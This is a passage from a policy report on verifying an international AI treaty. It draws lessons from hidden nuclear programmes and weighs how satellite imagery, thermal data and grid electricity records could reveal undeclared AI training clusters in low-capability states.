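Negotiators of an AI treaty would be tempted to grant similar exemptions, because most governments would have nothing to declare and no staff to handle declarations. An exemption for Malaysia would have looked sensible in 2020, before the rapid growth of its data centres. A light regime could still require states to file a declaration, even of zero, and to accept visits, both of which the 1974 text suspended. It could also require early notice of any new grid connection above, say, 5 MW. This would be very little work for a country with no data centres, and inspectors would learn from the notices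 when an exemption no longer made sense.

### Four hidden programmes

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it accounted for. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly developing enrichment equipment, partly in other buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. They learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them far wider access. In June that year they photographed lorries carrying away large magnet-based machines for enriching uranium, and in September they seized documents on bomb design. Baker writes that Iraq nearly succeeded despite inspections, and the shock drove governments to strengthen the system, which led to the Additional Protocol.

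In South Africa, inspectors confirmed that a weapons programme had ended. The country built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so it was not bound by a comprehensive safeguards agreement while it was building them. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. Inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. They checked years of operating records from the enrichment plant, compared the uranium that went in with what came out, and visited the former weapons sites. The government let them go almost anywhere they asked. Even so, they did not reach the broader conclusion until 17 years after de Klerk's speech.

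Libya's enrichment programme was exposed through its suppliers, without anyone first having to find a facility there. Libya had had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1980, but it was secretly buying enrichment equipment from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts made at a factory in Malaysia. Libya, which had already been talking to the two governments in secret, renounced its weapons programmes that December and let the IAEA in.

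Syria's case took the longest to settle. Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor in September 2007, and in 2008 the United States told the IAEA that it had been a reactor. By the time inspectors reached the site that June, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building. The inspectors' samples contained man-made uranium particles, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2011 (European Union, *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)*, 2026), but President Bashar al-Assad's government continued to deny that the building had been a reactor.

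Inspectors took more samples in 2024 at three places connected with the reactor. They found many man-made particles of natural uranium at one of them, some consistent with an early step in making fuel, the Arms Control Association (2025) reported. The fuel itself was found only after Assad had fallen and the new government had written to the IAEA, on 17 July 2026, to disclose a hidden store. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They confirmed about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). They found nothing at two other locations.

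Foreign intelligence agencies had known more than the inspectors, though not necessarily enough. Israel and the United States had watched a place called Site 99 for two years. Assad's government had kept material from the project there, according to two Israeli officials cited in Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Confirmation of the fuel came 19 years after the bombing.

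War, intelligence work, a seized shipment and changes of government or policy exposed these programmes, while routine inspection of declared sites exposed none of them. Baker's wider review likewise found that the older nuclear system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. All the weapons programmes it missed came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system, in which states have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

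That record is encouraging, but it would not include a state that was still hiding something successfully. States also choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and those with something to hide have good reason not to. Syria has never brought one into force. Because the record comes from states that volunteered, it doesn't show how well the same methods would work against a state that had joined under pressure.

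Baker advises setting up an incomplete system for AI early, with powers that governments can extend when they have the will, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The small quantities protocol is a reason to write those extensions in from the start, because 13 states still had the faulty text twenty years after the board found the problem.

### Where chips differ from uranium

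Handling uranium scatters microscopic particles that stay on walls and in soil for years, and a laboratory can often tell from them what someone did to the material. Running chips leaves no comparable residue. If an operator removed 30,000 chips the week before a visit, inspectors might find heavy transformers, cooling pipes and empty racks. These would give them good reason to be suspicious, but swab samples would not show what the chips had computed.

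Nuclear inspectors also track a material that is rare and radioactive, which Baker points out makes it unusually easy to trace. AI chips such as the H100 give off no radiation to detect, but a low-capability state has to get them from abroad and cannot make a secret supply. Uranium, by contrast, is in the ground in many countries, and South Africa mined its own. Libya is therefore probably the most useful of the four cases for AI, since intelligence agencies followed the goods from the factory instead of searching the country. A cluster also has to draw power steadily for months, whereas 73 tonnes of uranium metal can sit behind a wall and use none.

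Time works against AI inspectors. A secret bomb programme usually takes many years, and each year gives somebody a fresh chance to defect, talk or photograph a lorry. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all methods together have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a project in any one year:

Ten-year project: 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Eighteen-month project: 1 − 0.8^1.5 ≈ 28%

A cluster in an existing building could plausibly go from first delivery to finished model in 18 months. Nuclear inspectors' record may be due in large part to how slowly nuclear programmes move, so AI inspectors could do much worse with equally good methods.

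Late discovery is also less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. South Africa could dismantle its bombs, and the IAEA could put Syria's uranium under guard after 19 years, but a trained model is a file. Once somebody has copied it abroad, closing the cluster prevents further training but does not remove the copy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore argues that a system which finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information rather than a warning.

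### Between a missile silo and a brewery

Some weapons are much easier than others to tell apart from civilian industry, and Daley illustrates this with a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large and fixed in place, and it looks like little else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a plant full of commercial secrets, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate. Daley places AI training clusters between the two. They are industrial installations with thousands of specialised chips, heavy power use and a supply chain with few suppliers, but the same cluster can serve a permitted research project, a chatbot company or an army.

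That mixture of uses is less of a problem in a low-capability state than in the case Daley considers, an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Monitors of that agreement would have to learn what a known cluster was computing without learning its owner's secrets. If a country has declared no cluster, finding 30,000 linked AI chips would establish a violation, whatever they were running. Inspectors would still have to tell an AI hall from an ordinary data centre before entering, and a foreign company renting space there might object to visitors as strongly as it would at home.

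Concerns about secrecy need not stop states from disclosing where sensitive sites are. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. A list of data centres seems a smaller request.

Clusters may become more like fermenters. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Under this and other pessimistic assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. That would depend mainly on special verification hardware inside data centres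 that a state has agreed to open. They expect monitoring from outside to reveal only broad features of another state's activity, such as its investments in computing and power. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer, without a new training run, so the size of training runs will not always indicate how dangerous models are.

Daley thinks that "we will not prove the negative" and that governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they did not choose either number. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Negotiators who could not agree on how to search for 5,000 chips could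 similarly exclude clusters of that size by setting the reporting threshold at 30,000.

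## Can satellites find a data centre that nobody declared?

A satellite can photograph a building without the host government's permission, so imagery is a good starting point in a country that has declared nothing. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, which is enough to count the fans on some cooling equipment. The roof hides the chips, so analysts look for the equipment that a hall full of chips needs around it. Most of that equipment is there because chips use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat.

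### What a data centre looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, describes these and several others in more detail.

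| Feature | Why it is there | Appearance from above | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | To blow heat away with fans | Long boxes in rows, with many small fans on top | Hospitals, hotels and large offices have them too |
| Cooling towers | To carry heat away by evaporating water | Blocks with a few fans, each up to several metres across | So do some factories and very large buildings |
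| Substation | To step high-voltage power down for the site | An open grey lot with transformers and steel frames | Often indoors in China and the Gulf, and may serve a neighbour |
| Backup generators | To keep the site running in a power cut | Narrow boxes in a row beside the hall, without fans | Some sites have far less backup than they draw |
| Gas turbines | To supply the site's main power | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites have none |
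| Main hall | To house the racks | A very large, flat, pale roof | Much like a warehouse, apart from the lorries |

Cooling equipment is the best clue. A hall that draws 40 MW has to get rid of about 40 MW of heat day and night, and in most modern AI data centres the machines that do this are too big to fit inside. The large fans of a cooling tower are fairly easy to recognise, but the small fans on a chiller show up only in the sharpest images. In slightly worse ones, an analyst may see a row of boxes and not know what they are.

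Power lines are a less dependable sign. Good images can show the lines and their pylons, and following a line to its end can reveal a large user of electricity. But the last stretch may run underground, and a small cluster may not need a new substation. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, an existing substation next door supplied 8 MW, more than the 6.5 MW that the smallest reference cluster would draw.

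A data centre is easier to spot during construction than afterwards. According to the Federation of American Scientists, builders usually clear the site, mark out the halls, lay foundations and put up a steel frame, then add the roof, the outer walls and the cooling and power equipment before switching anything on. The floor is open to the sky for some months, and an analyst can sometimes work out from the foundations how many rows of racks the hall will hold. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph land every few days, and the images are free. The pixels are ten metres wide, which is too coarse to show cooling fans but fine enough to show freshly cleared ground and new buildings.

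An inspectorate could therefore use free images to list every large new building in a country, then buy high-resolution images of only those buildings. This method would miss clusters installed in existing buildings. xAI put Colossus in a disused appliance factory, so most of the construction stages had ended years before the chips arrived.

### From fans to megawatts

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that power is the first thing the group wants to know and often the thing it has least information about. Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity follows closely from what a satellite can see: its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the area it covers. Two formulas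 do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling equipment also removes from lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power capacity divided by that of the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everybody else, unless it has better information.

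At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit states the flow of water through the towers, which allows a check:

144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. A searcher might have little equipment to spot, because each of the Omaha towers removes about 30 MW of heat and two would be enough for the middle reference cluster. The largest cluster would need 14 towers, and the smallest would need about a fifth of one tower's capacity.

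The method is usually less accurate than it was for Omaha. According to the manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, though it had tuned the model partly on the same data. It expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimated 40 MW, the true figure would usually be between 29 and 56 MW.

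Mistaking one machine for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources makes such errors easier to catch. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

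Estimating computing power from megawatts also requires a guess about which chips are installed. Epoch AI bases its guess on the chips the owner was buying at the time, but nobody can look up the owner of an undeclared building. The guess matters more as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then supply 2.7 times as much computing power as in September 2026. For a treaty that counts FLOP, even an accurate power reading therefore leaves a wide range of possible computing power.

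### When pictures contradict a press release

The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images add to company statements, using two sites whose locations it already knew. One was a data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. An analyst compared Khazna's announcements with images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had also promised a working data centre by the third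 quarter of 2025. It later gave December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

The earliest picture is the most relevant to finding hidden sites. Taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, it shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. At the time, these could have been for almost any construction project. The analyst could recognise them as the start of a data centre because Khazna had since said so.

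In Memphis, the analyst identified the main features of Colossus from above. The local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 MW, and a third substation in the picture was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was also 150 MW. The utility's plans matched this estimate. Epoch AI's cooling method was much less precise, putting the whole site at roughly 200 to 500 MW against a published 300 MW.

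Images also exposed a breach of the rules at xAI's site in Memphis. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing them. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that the authorities had by then approved permanently. An AI inspectorate could similarly check a declared site by comparing the owner's report with the equipment visible outside.

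The Federation of American Scientists is much less hopeful about finding sites. It says this kind of imagery is poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, and that even very large ones may look too generic for an analyst to recognise without already knowing where they are. The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so the middle reference cluster would fall below its range.

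### How Epoch AI finds its sites

Epoch AI's experience is more encouraging, although its searches usually start from company announcements, news stories, commercial databases, social media and its own earlier research rather than from satellite images. For example, it learned of new Amazon data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Knowing only that they were in Madison County, analysts searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same business park.

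The analysts who made these discoveries knew roughly where to look and, in Mississippi, what the company's buildings looked like. Paraguay is more than 200 times as large as Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and a secret builder there might not use a familiar design. Academic work also tends to start from a list. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) takes addresses from a commercial directory, then uses images to check that a plausible building stands at each one.

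Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its set of data centres contained 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide, 404 Media reported. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79. The set grew from 75 sites in early August to 96, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* and its later totals.

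Epoch AI's 46 per cent coverage doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden cluster, because Epoch AI doesn't try to list every data centre. It favours the largest sites, concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so many of the missing chips are probably in older or smaller buildings that nobody is hiding. The 96 sites average 157 MW of IT power, several times what the middle reference cluster would need. Coverage also trebled in 13 months while the world's stock of chips was growing, which suggests that it had been low in large part because of limited effort. A government with more analysts and its own spy satellites should do better.

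However, the sites in the set are mostly those whose owners announced them, applied for permits or attracted reporters. Without those clues, analysts would lose their usual starting point. Even complete coverage would show only that images and public records together can locate data centres that appear in public records. A better test would be to give analysts a country whose data centres someone else had already listed, withhold the list, and count how many they found.

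### Searching by machine

Software can process far more satellite images than people can. In *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained classifiers to find data centres using 79 scenes from the American satellite Landsat 8. The Federation of American Scientists still describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, because it would require many training images and data centres resemble other industrial buildings.

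Satellites can probably now find large undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports results from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. The classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Ten megawatts corresponds to roughly 8,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this threshold rests on a single open analysis, and that more effort or better satellites might find smaller sites.

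A hit rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, since software that flagged every building would also recognise every data centre. A system for finding oil refineries gives a better idea of what happens in a search of a whole country. In tests, the model in *OGNet* (2020) found every refinery, and three quarters of the places it flagged really were refineries. Its developers then ran it across the continental United States:

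| | Test images | Search of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known refineries found | 100% | 73.5% (108 of 147) |
| Share of detections that were real | 75% | 24% (450 of 1,902) |

The 450 real sites include 336 petroleum terminals, which look similar, and the developers had already excluded two regions with many false alarms. The model performed worse on both counts outside the test set, and Clymer's classifier might well do the same. But the search also found six refineries and 142 terminals that were missing from four public databases, so software can find unlisted industrial sites, at least when nobody is trying to hide them.

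The false alarms may be manageable. The 1,452 wrong detections are about one per 5,600 square kilometres. At that rate, a search of Paraguay would produce about 73 false alarms, which one analyst could look through in a day or two. The country would probably contain at most one hidden cluster, so almost all detections would be false. The analyst could easily dismiss most of them with a sharper image, but inspectors would need other evidence to resolve the rest.

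Software can search satellite images of a whcountry-sized area within hours. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched all of Pennsylvania for gas wells in two hours. It found 94 per cent of the wells in its test images, and 90 per cent of the sites it flagged were wells. At that pace, it would search Paraguay in about seven hours. The system still found 88 per cent of wells in free, coarser Sentinel-2 images, but the cooling equipment on a 10 MW data hall does not stand out in such images the way a gas well's large cleared pad does.

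### Looking for the heat

Ordinary satellite images show what somebody has built. Thermal images can also show whether the equipment is running, because they record infrared radiation, which depends mainly on a surface's temperature. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which imagery analysts and student researchers compared thermal and ordinary images of nuclear sites and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating.

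The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company. In December 2025 it released an image of a bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, so each pixel covers about as much ground as a parking space. That is sharp enough to show rows of machines but not individual fans. SatVu says the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards are each visible, and that the image shows which sections of the campus are running and which are idle (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). This would help inspectors distinguish a working cluster from a half-built shell or an empty warehouse with an oversized grid connection.

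The demonstration was easy because SatVu knew where the Rockdale site was and the site is large. It uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, which is more than 17 times as much as the middle reference cluster. A bitcoin mine also gives off the same kind of heat as an AI cluster, so inspectors could not tell from the picture which of the two they had found. The camera on HotSat-1, the satellite that took the picture, later failed, Payload reports. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026 and by May was publishing images from it, including one of a large oil refinery in India.

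Independent research gives reason for caution about coarser thermal data. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a study that used 13 years of satellite measurements to compare 12 data centres near Tokyo with other sites nearby. An earlier study had claimed that data centres warm the surrounding land by about 2 °C on average, up to 10 kilometres away. The Tokyo researchers calculated that this would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the buildings can release. They found very little warming of the surface at night. During the day the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data centre opened, because its pale roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it had replaced.

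Strong midday sun delivers about one kilowatt per square metre, so 40 MW of waste heat is no more than the sunlight that falls on four hectares. The cooling equipment also releases most of that heat into moving air or water vapour, so comparatively little of it warms the roof. Friedland (2025) has been exploring whether Landsat 8 can measure the temperature of a data centre in Atlanta, but each pixel from the satellite's thermal sensor covers a square 100 metres wide, and a 10 MW hall might fill only a fifth of that area.

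The Tokyo results are compatible with SatVu's Rockdale image, because they concern the average temperature of land around data centres, whereas the image shows individual machines. But the Tokyo results do make it unlikely that inspectors could find data centres by scanning a whole country for warm spots with free thermal data. High-resolution thermal images are more useful for checking buildings that other evidence has made suspicious, preferably at night, when the sun isn't heating them.

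### Which clusters would show up?

Small sites are the biggest gap in satellite detection. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as a cluster shrinks. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a hall of about 2,000 square metres and typically needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. A tower would look odd on a building that size, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the sort of chillers found on a supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Looking for towers can also miss very large sites, since some, such as Stargate Abilene, use air-cooled chillers instead.

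Even a large data centre can be hard to recognise from above. In a shared industrial building, heavy power and cooling equipment already has another explanation. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI says that one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each rack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that underwater and otherwise well-hidden sites would be hard to find. An underground hall would have no roof to photograph. A more common problem is cloud, which can hide a site for weeks in the rainy tropics, where many low-capability states are.

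Data centres without AI chips cause the opposite problem, false alarms, because they also have substations, generators and usually chillers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. The share has surely fallen since, but inspectors would still find many halls full of web servers and bank records. They could ask to visit every large data centre in a country with three, but doing the same in Johor, which has many more, would be a serious undertaking.

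In their MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart say a single data centre with 100,000 H100s is probably detectable. But they worry that a state could likely hide 5,000 chips at a time, and that new training methods would let it combine many such clusters. They would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into finding buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view on size. If nobody is hiding anything, they expect most sites to be detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If somebody is, they don't think inspectors can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Applied to the three reference clusters, the evidence supports rough judgements like these:

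| Reference size | What there is to see | If nobody hides it | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (400 MW) | A campus with large substations and long rows of cooling equipment | Almost certain to be found | Probably found |
| 30,000 (40 MW) | One large hall with two big cooling towers or a few dozen chillers | Probably found | Could well be missed |
| 5,000 (6.5 MW) | Cooling and power equipment that would suit a hospital or factory | Probably missed | Almost certainly missed |

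The top row is the most certain, because a 400 MW site would be about twice as large as the average site Epoch AI tracks, and building one takes a long time and a lot of land. In the bottom row, 6.5 MW lies between the largest site Clymer's classifier missed and the smallest size at which it was reliable, so a good analyst might occasionally find such a site by luck. The middle row is the least certain, since it depends heavily on how many similar buildings the country has.

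The middle cluster, with 30,000 H100-equivalents, will also become harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per watt. If that continues, the cluster will need less than 10 MW within three years, which is below the smallest size at which Clymer's classifier found any data centres.

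## Would electricity data give it away?

A training cluster that looks like a warehouse from above still draws electricity day and night. AI chips are expensive and soon become outdated, so anyone training a model keeps them running. Engineers measure how steady a customer's demand is by its load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Most businesses close at night, which gives them a load factor of about 0.5, according to Parshall (2026) in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. A training cluster's load factor is close to 1. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. An operator could imitate an office by switching the chips off every night, but would then need about twice as many to finish training in the same time.

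Where a cluster's electricity use appears in the records depends on how the operator gets the power. If the operator pays for it directly, the utility's records show a large, steady customer. If the operator steals it, the gap between what the utility sends out and what it bills widens. If the cluster shares a meter with a steelworks, its use is included in the steelworks' bill. In all three cases, either the country's power stations must generate more or other users must get less. Only a cluster with its own generator stays out of the grid's accounts.

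### How much of a country's power would it take?

A year has 8,760 hours, so the middle reference cluster uses:

40 MW × 8,760 hours = 350,400 MWh ≈ 0.35 TWh

The largest uses ten times as much, 3.5 TWh, and the smallest about 0.06 TWh. How conspicuous that is depends on the country.

Bhutan has a small grid. It used 5.9 TWh at home in 2023, or 52.84 per cent of a total supply of 11,158 GWh, according to official accounts cited in The Bhutanese's *Hydropower in the country faces declining exports and growing local demand*. National consumption in Kazakhstan and Iran can be estimated from officials' statements about cryptocurrency mining. Kazakhstan's vice minister of energy said in November 2021 that demand had risen abnormally by about 8 per cent, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*. That implies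 an average load of 12,500 to 15,000 MW. In July 2025, an official of Tavanir, Iran's state grid company, said legal and illegal mining together used nearly 2,000 MW, or about 5 per cent of consumption, Iran International reported. That implies total consumption of about 40,000 MW.

| Country | National consumption | 6.5 MW cluster | 40 MW cluster | 400 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan (2023) | 5.9 TWh | 1% | 6% | 59% |
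| Kazakhstan (2021) | 110–130 TWh | 0.05% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Iran (2025) | About 350 TWh | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

These shares have to stand out against ordinary growth. Kazakhstan's demand had historically risen by 1 or 2 per cent a year, which is 125 to 300 MW, so a normal year's growth could hide several 40 MW clusters. A 400 MW cluster would more than double the growth rate and draw questions. In Iran, where summer demand has passed 70,000 MW, even 400 MW is a small part of the difference in demand between a mild day and a hot one.

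A 40 MW cluster running all year would use about 6 per cent of Bhutan's electricity, but it could be hard to spot because the country's consumption rose by 61 per cent in 2023 alone. That increase of 2.2 TWh would be enough to run six such clusters. Checking national consumption data works in a small grid where little else is changing, and it works better for a cluster that runs all year. A single 100-day run at 40 MW uses about 0.1 TWh, or 1.6 per cent of Bhutan's annual total.

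Some heavy industry draws power as steadily as a cluster, which makes the search harder. A large aluminium smelter can draw more than 1,000 MW around the clock. Desalination by reverse osmosis takes roughly 3.5 kWh per cubic metre, so a plant producing 275,000 cubic metres a day draws 40 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that telephone exchanges, cold stores, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use barely more or less power by day than by night. They conclude that a utility can see a continuous load of 10 MW but can't tell from its size that it is an AI cluster.

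### Who has the figures?

Wasil and colleagues distinguish passive from active monitoring. Passive monitoring uses existing grid data, which a foreign government might have to obtain by espionage. Active monitoring uses devices installed to measure the grid. In practice, there are several levels of access.

| Source | Access needed | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National statistics | None | Months to a couple of years | One total for the year, in broad categories |
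| Grid operator's hourly load | Public in some countries, a request or espionage elsewhere | Hours to weeks | Power cuts distort it |
| Records of large customers | The utility's cooperation | About a month | The host can edit them |
| Sensors on lines and transformers | Permission to install them, or a covert operation | Minutes | A country needs thousands |
| Fuel deliveries | Customs, pipeline and depot records | Weeks | Useful only against on-site generation |

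National statistics arrive too late to stop a training run. BBS's *Hydropower earnings offset by soaring fuel import costs* (2025) reported Bhutan's 2024 figures on 20 November 2025. A 100-day run that began on 1 January 2024 would have ended 19 months earlier. Monthly figures come out faster, but they may not show how much electricity the country used. Business Bhutan's *Electricity fosters structural transformation of the Economy* gives Bhutan's generation for each of the first three months of 2026, but domestic sales only in money. Generation in March was 75 GWh higher than a year earlier. A 40 MW cluster uses about 30 GWh a month, and in a country that runs on hydropower, a wet spring or a new dam can easily raise generation by more than that.

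Hourly load data is better. Analysts can look at the quietest hours of the night in mild weather, when a steady load like a cluster's makes up its largest share of the total. But many poorer countries don't publish hourly data, and power cuts make it hard to interpret. If a utility is already short of power, a new cluster doesn't raise national consumption, because the utility cuts off some neighbourhoods for longer. Iran's shortage is an extreme case. In March 2025, the head of its power plants' trade association predicted a shortfall of 25,000 MW, a third of national consumption.

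The utility's list of large customers is by far the most useful of these sources. Parshall cites figures for 559 feeders at one American utility. Feeders are the lines that run from a local substation to a neighbourhood, and their median peak load was about 6.5 MW, which is what the smallest reference cluster draws. An operator connecting even 5,000 chips would therefore need as much power as a typical feeder carries at its peak, and the utility's engineers would have to plan for it.

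This seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart, who think a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW (as much as 5,500 American homes), has "likely too small of a footprint" to show up in power data. But they are considering a state that hides clusters from foreigners, while Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the grid's measurements. The local utility would easily notice the cluster's load, which is too small to see in a national total.

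A government hiding a cluster could delete it from the customer records, but would then have to make the rest of the electricity accounts balance, because generation plus imports must equal consumption plus exports plus losses. In Bhutan in 2023, exports took 46.10 per cent of supply and domestic use 52.84 per cent, which left about 1 per cent, or a steady 13.5 MW, for everything else. A 40 MW cluster is too large to fit in that remainder, so the government would have to disguise it as another customer or understate generation. Bhutan also trades its power with India, so India meters the exports too.

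Most grids lose far more. Parshall gives Brazil's losses in 2023 as 14.1 per cent of the energy put into the grid, and attributes nearly half of those losses to theft, faulty metering and similar causes. In a country with Kazakhstan's demand, the same rate of theft and metering losses would come to around 900 MW. Good accounting doesn't solve the problem on a large grid either. In Britain, the uncertainty in annual distribution losses is 0.15 to 0.3 per cent of the power distributed. On a grid the size of Iran's, that is 60 to 120 MW, so a 40 MW cluster would be within the margin of error even if Iran measured its losses as accurately as Britain does.

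British Columbia gives an idea of how long a good utility takes to close such gaps. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 GWh a year, an average of 97 MW and about a seventh of the losses in which the theft was hidden. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, had known about the thefts since at least 2006, but Parshall estimates that it was catching perhaps a tenth of the thieves each year. It then installed smart meters and used some 9,000 measuring points to compare the power each feeder carried with the amount billed to customers. BC Hydro says the whole programme cut theft by more than 80 per cent. This method would find a cluster that stole its power but not one that paid for it, because the bills would account for its consumption.

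Sensors might eventually detect training itself. In a large run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when a declared data centre hides training among the work of answering users. Varying the actual amount of work in each step weakened the detector, but over a long run it still caught most of the disguised jobs within a day. However, this method needs a meter at the building. Parshall tested similar ideas further up the grid and found the false alarms prohibitive. One a day on each of America's 200,000 feeders would be six million a month.

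### What illegal miners got away with

Cryptocurrency miners run racks of specialised computers day and night to earn digital coins such as bitcoin. Several governments have searched for illegal miners for years, so mining is the best available test of how well electricity data can reveal hidden computing.

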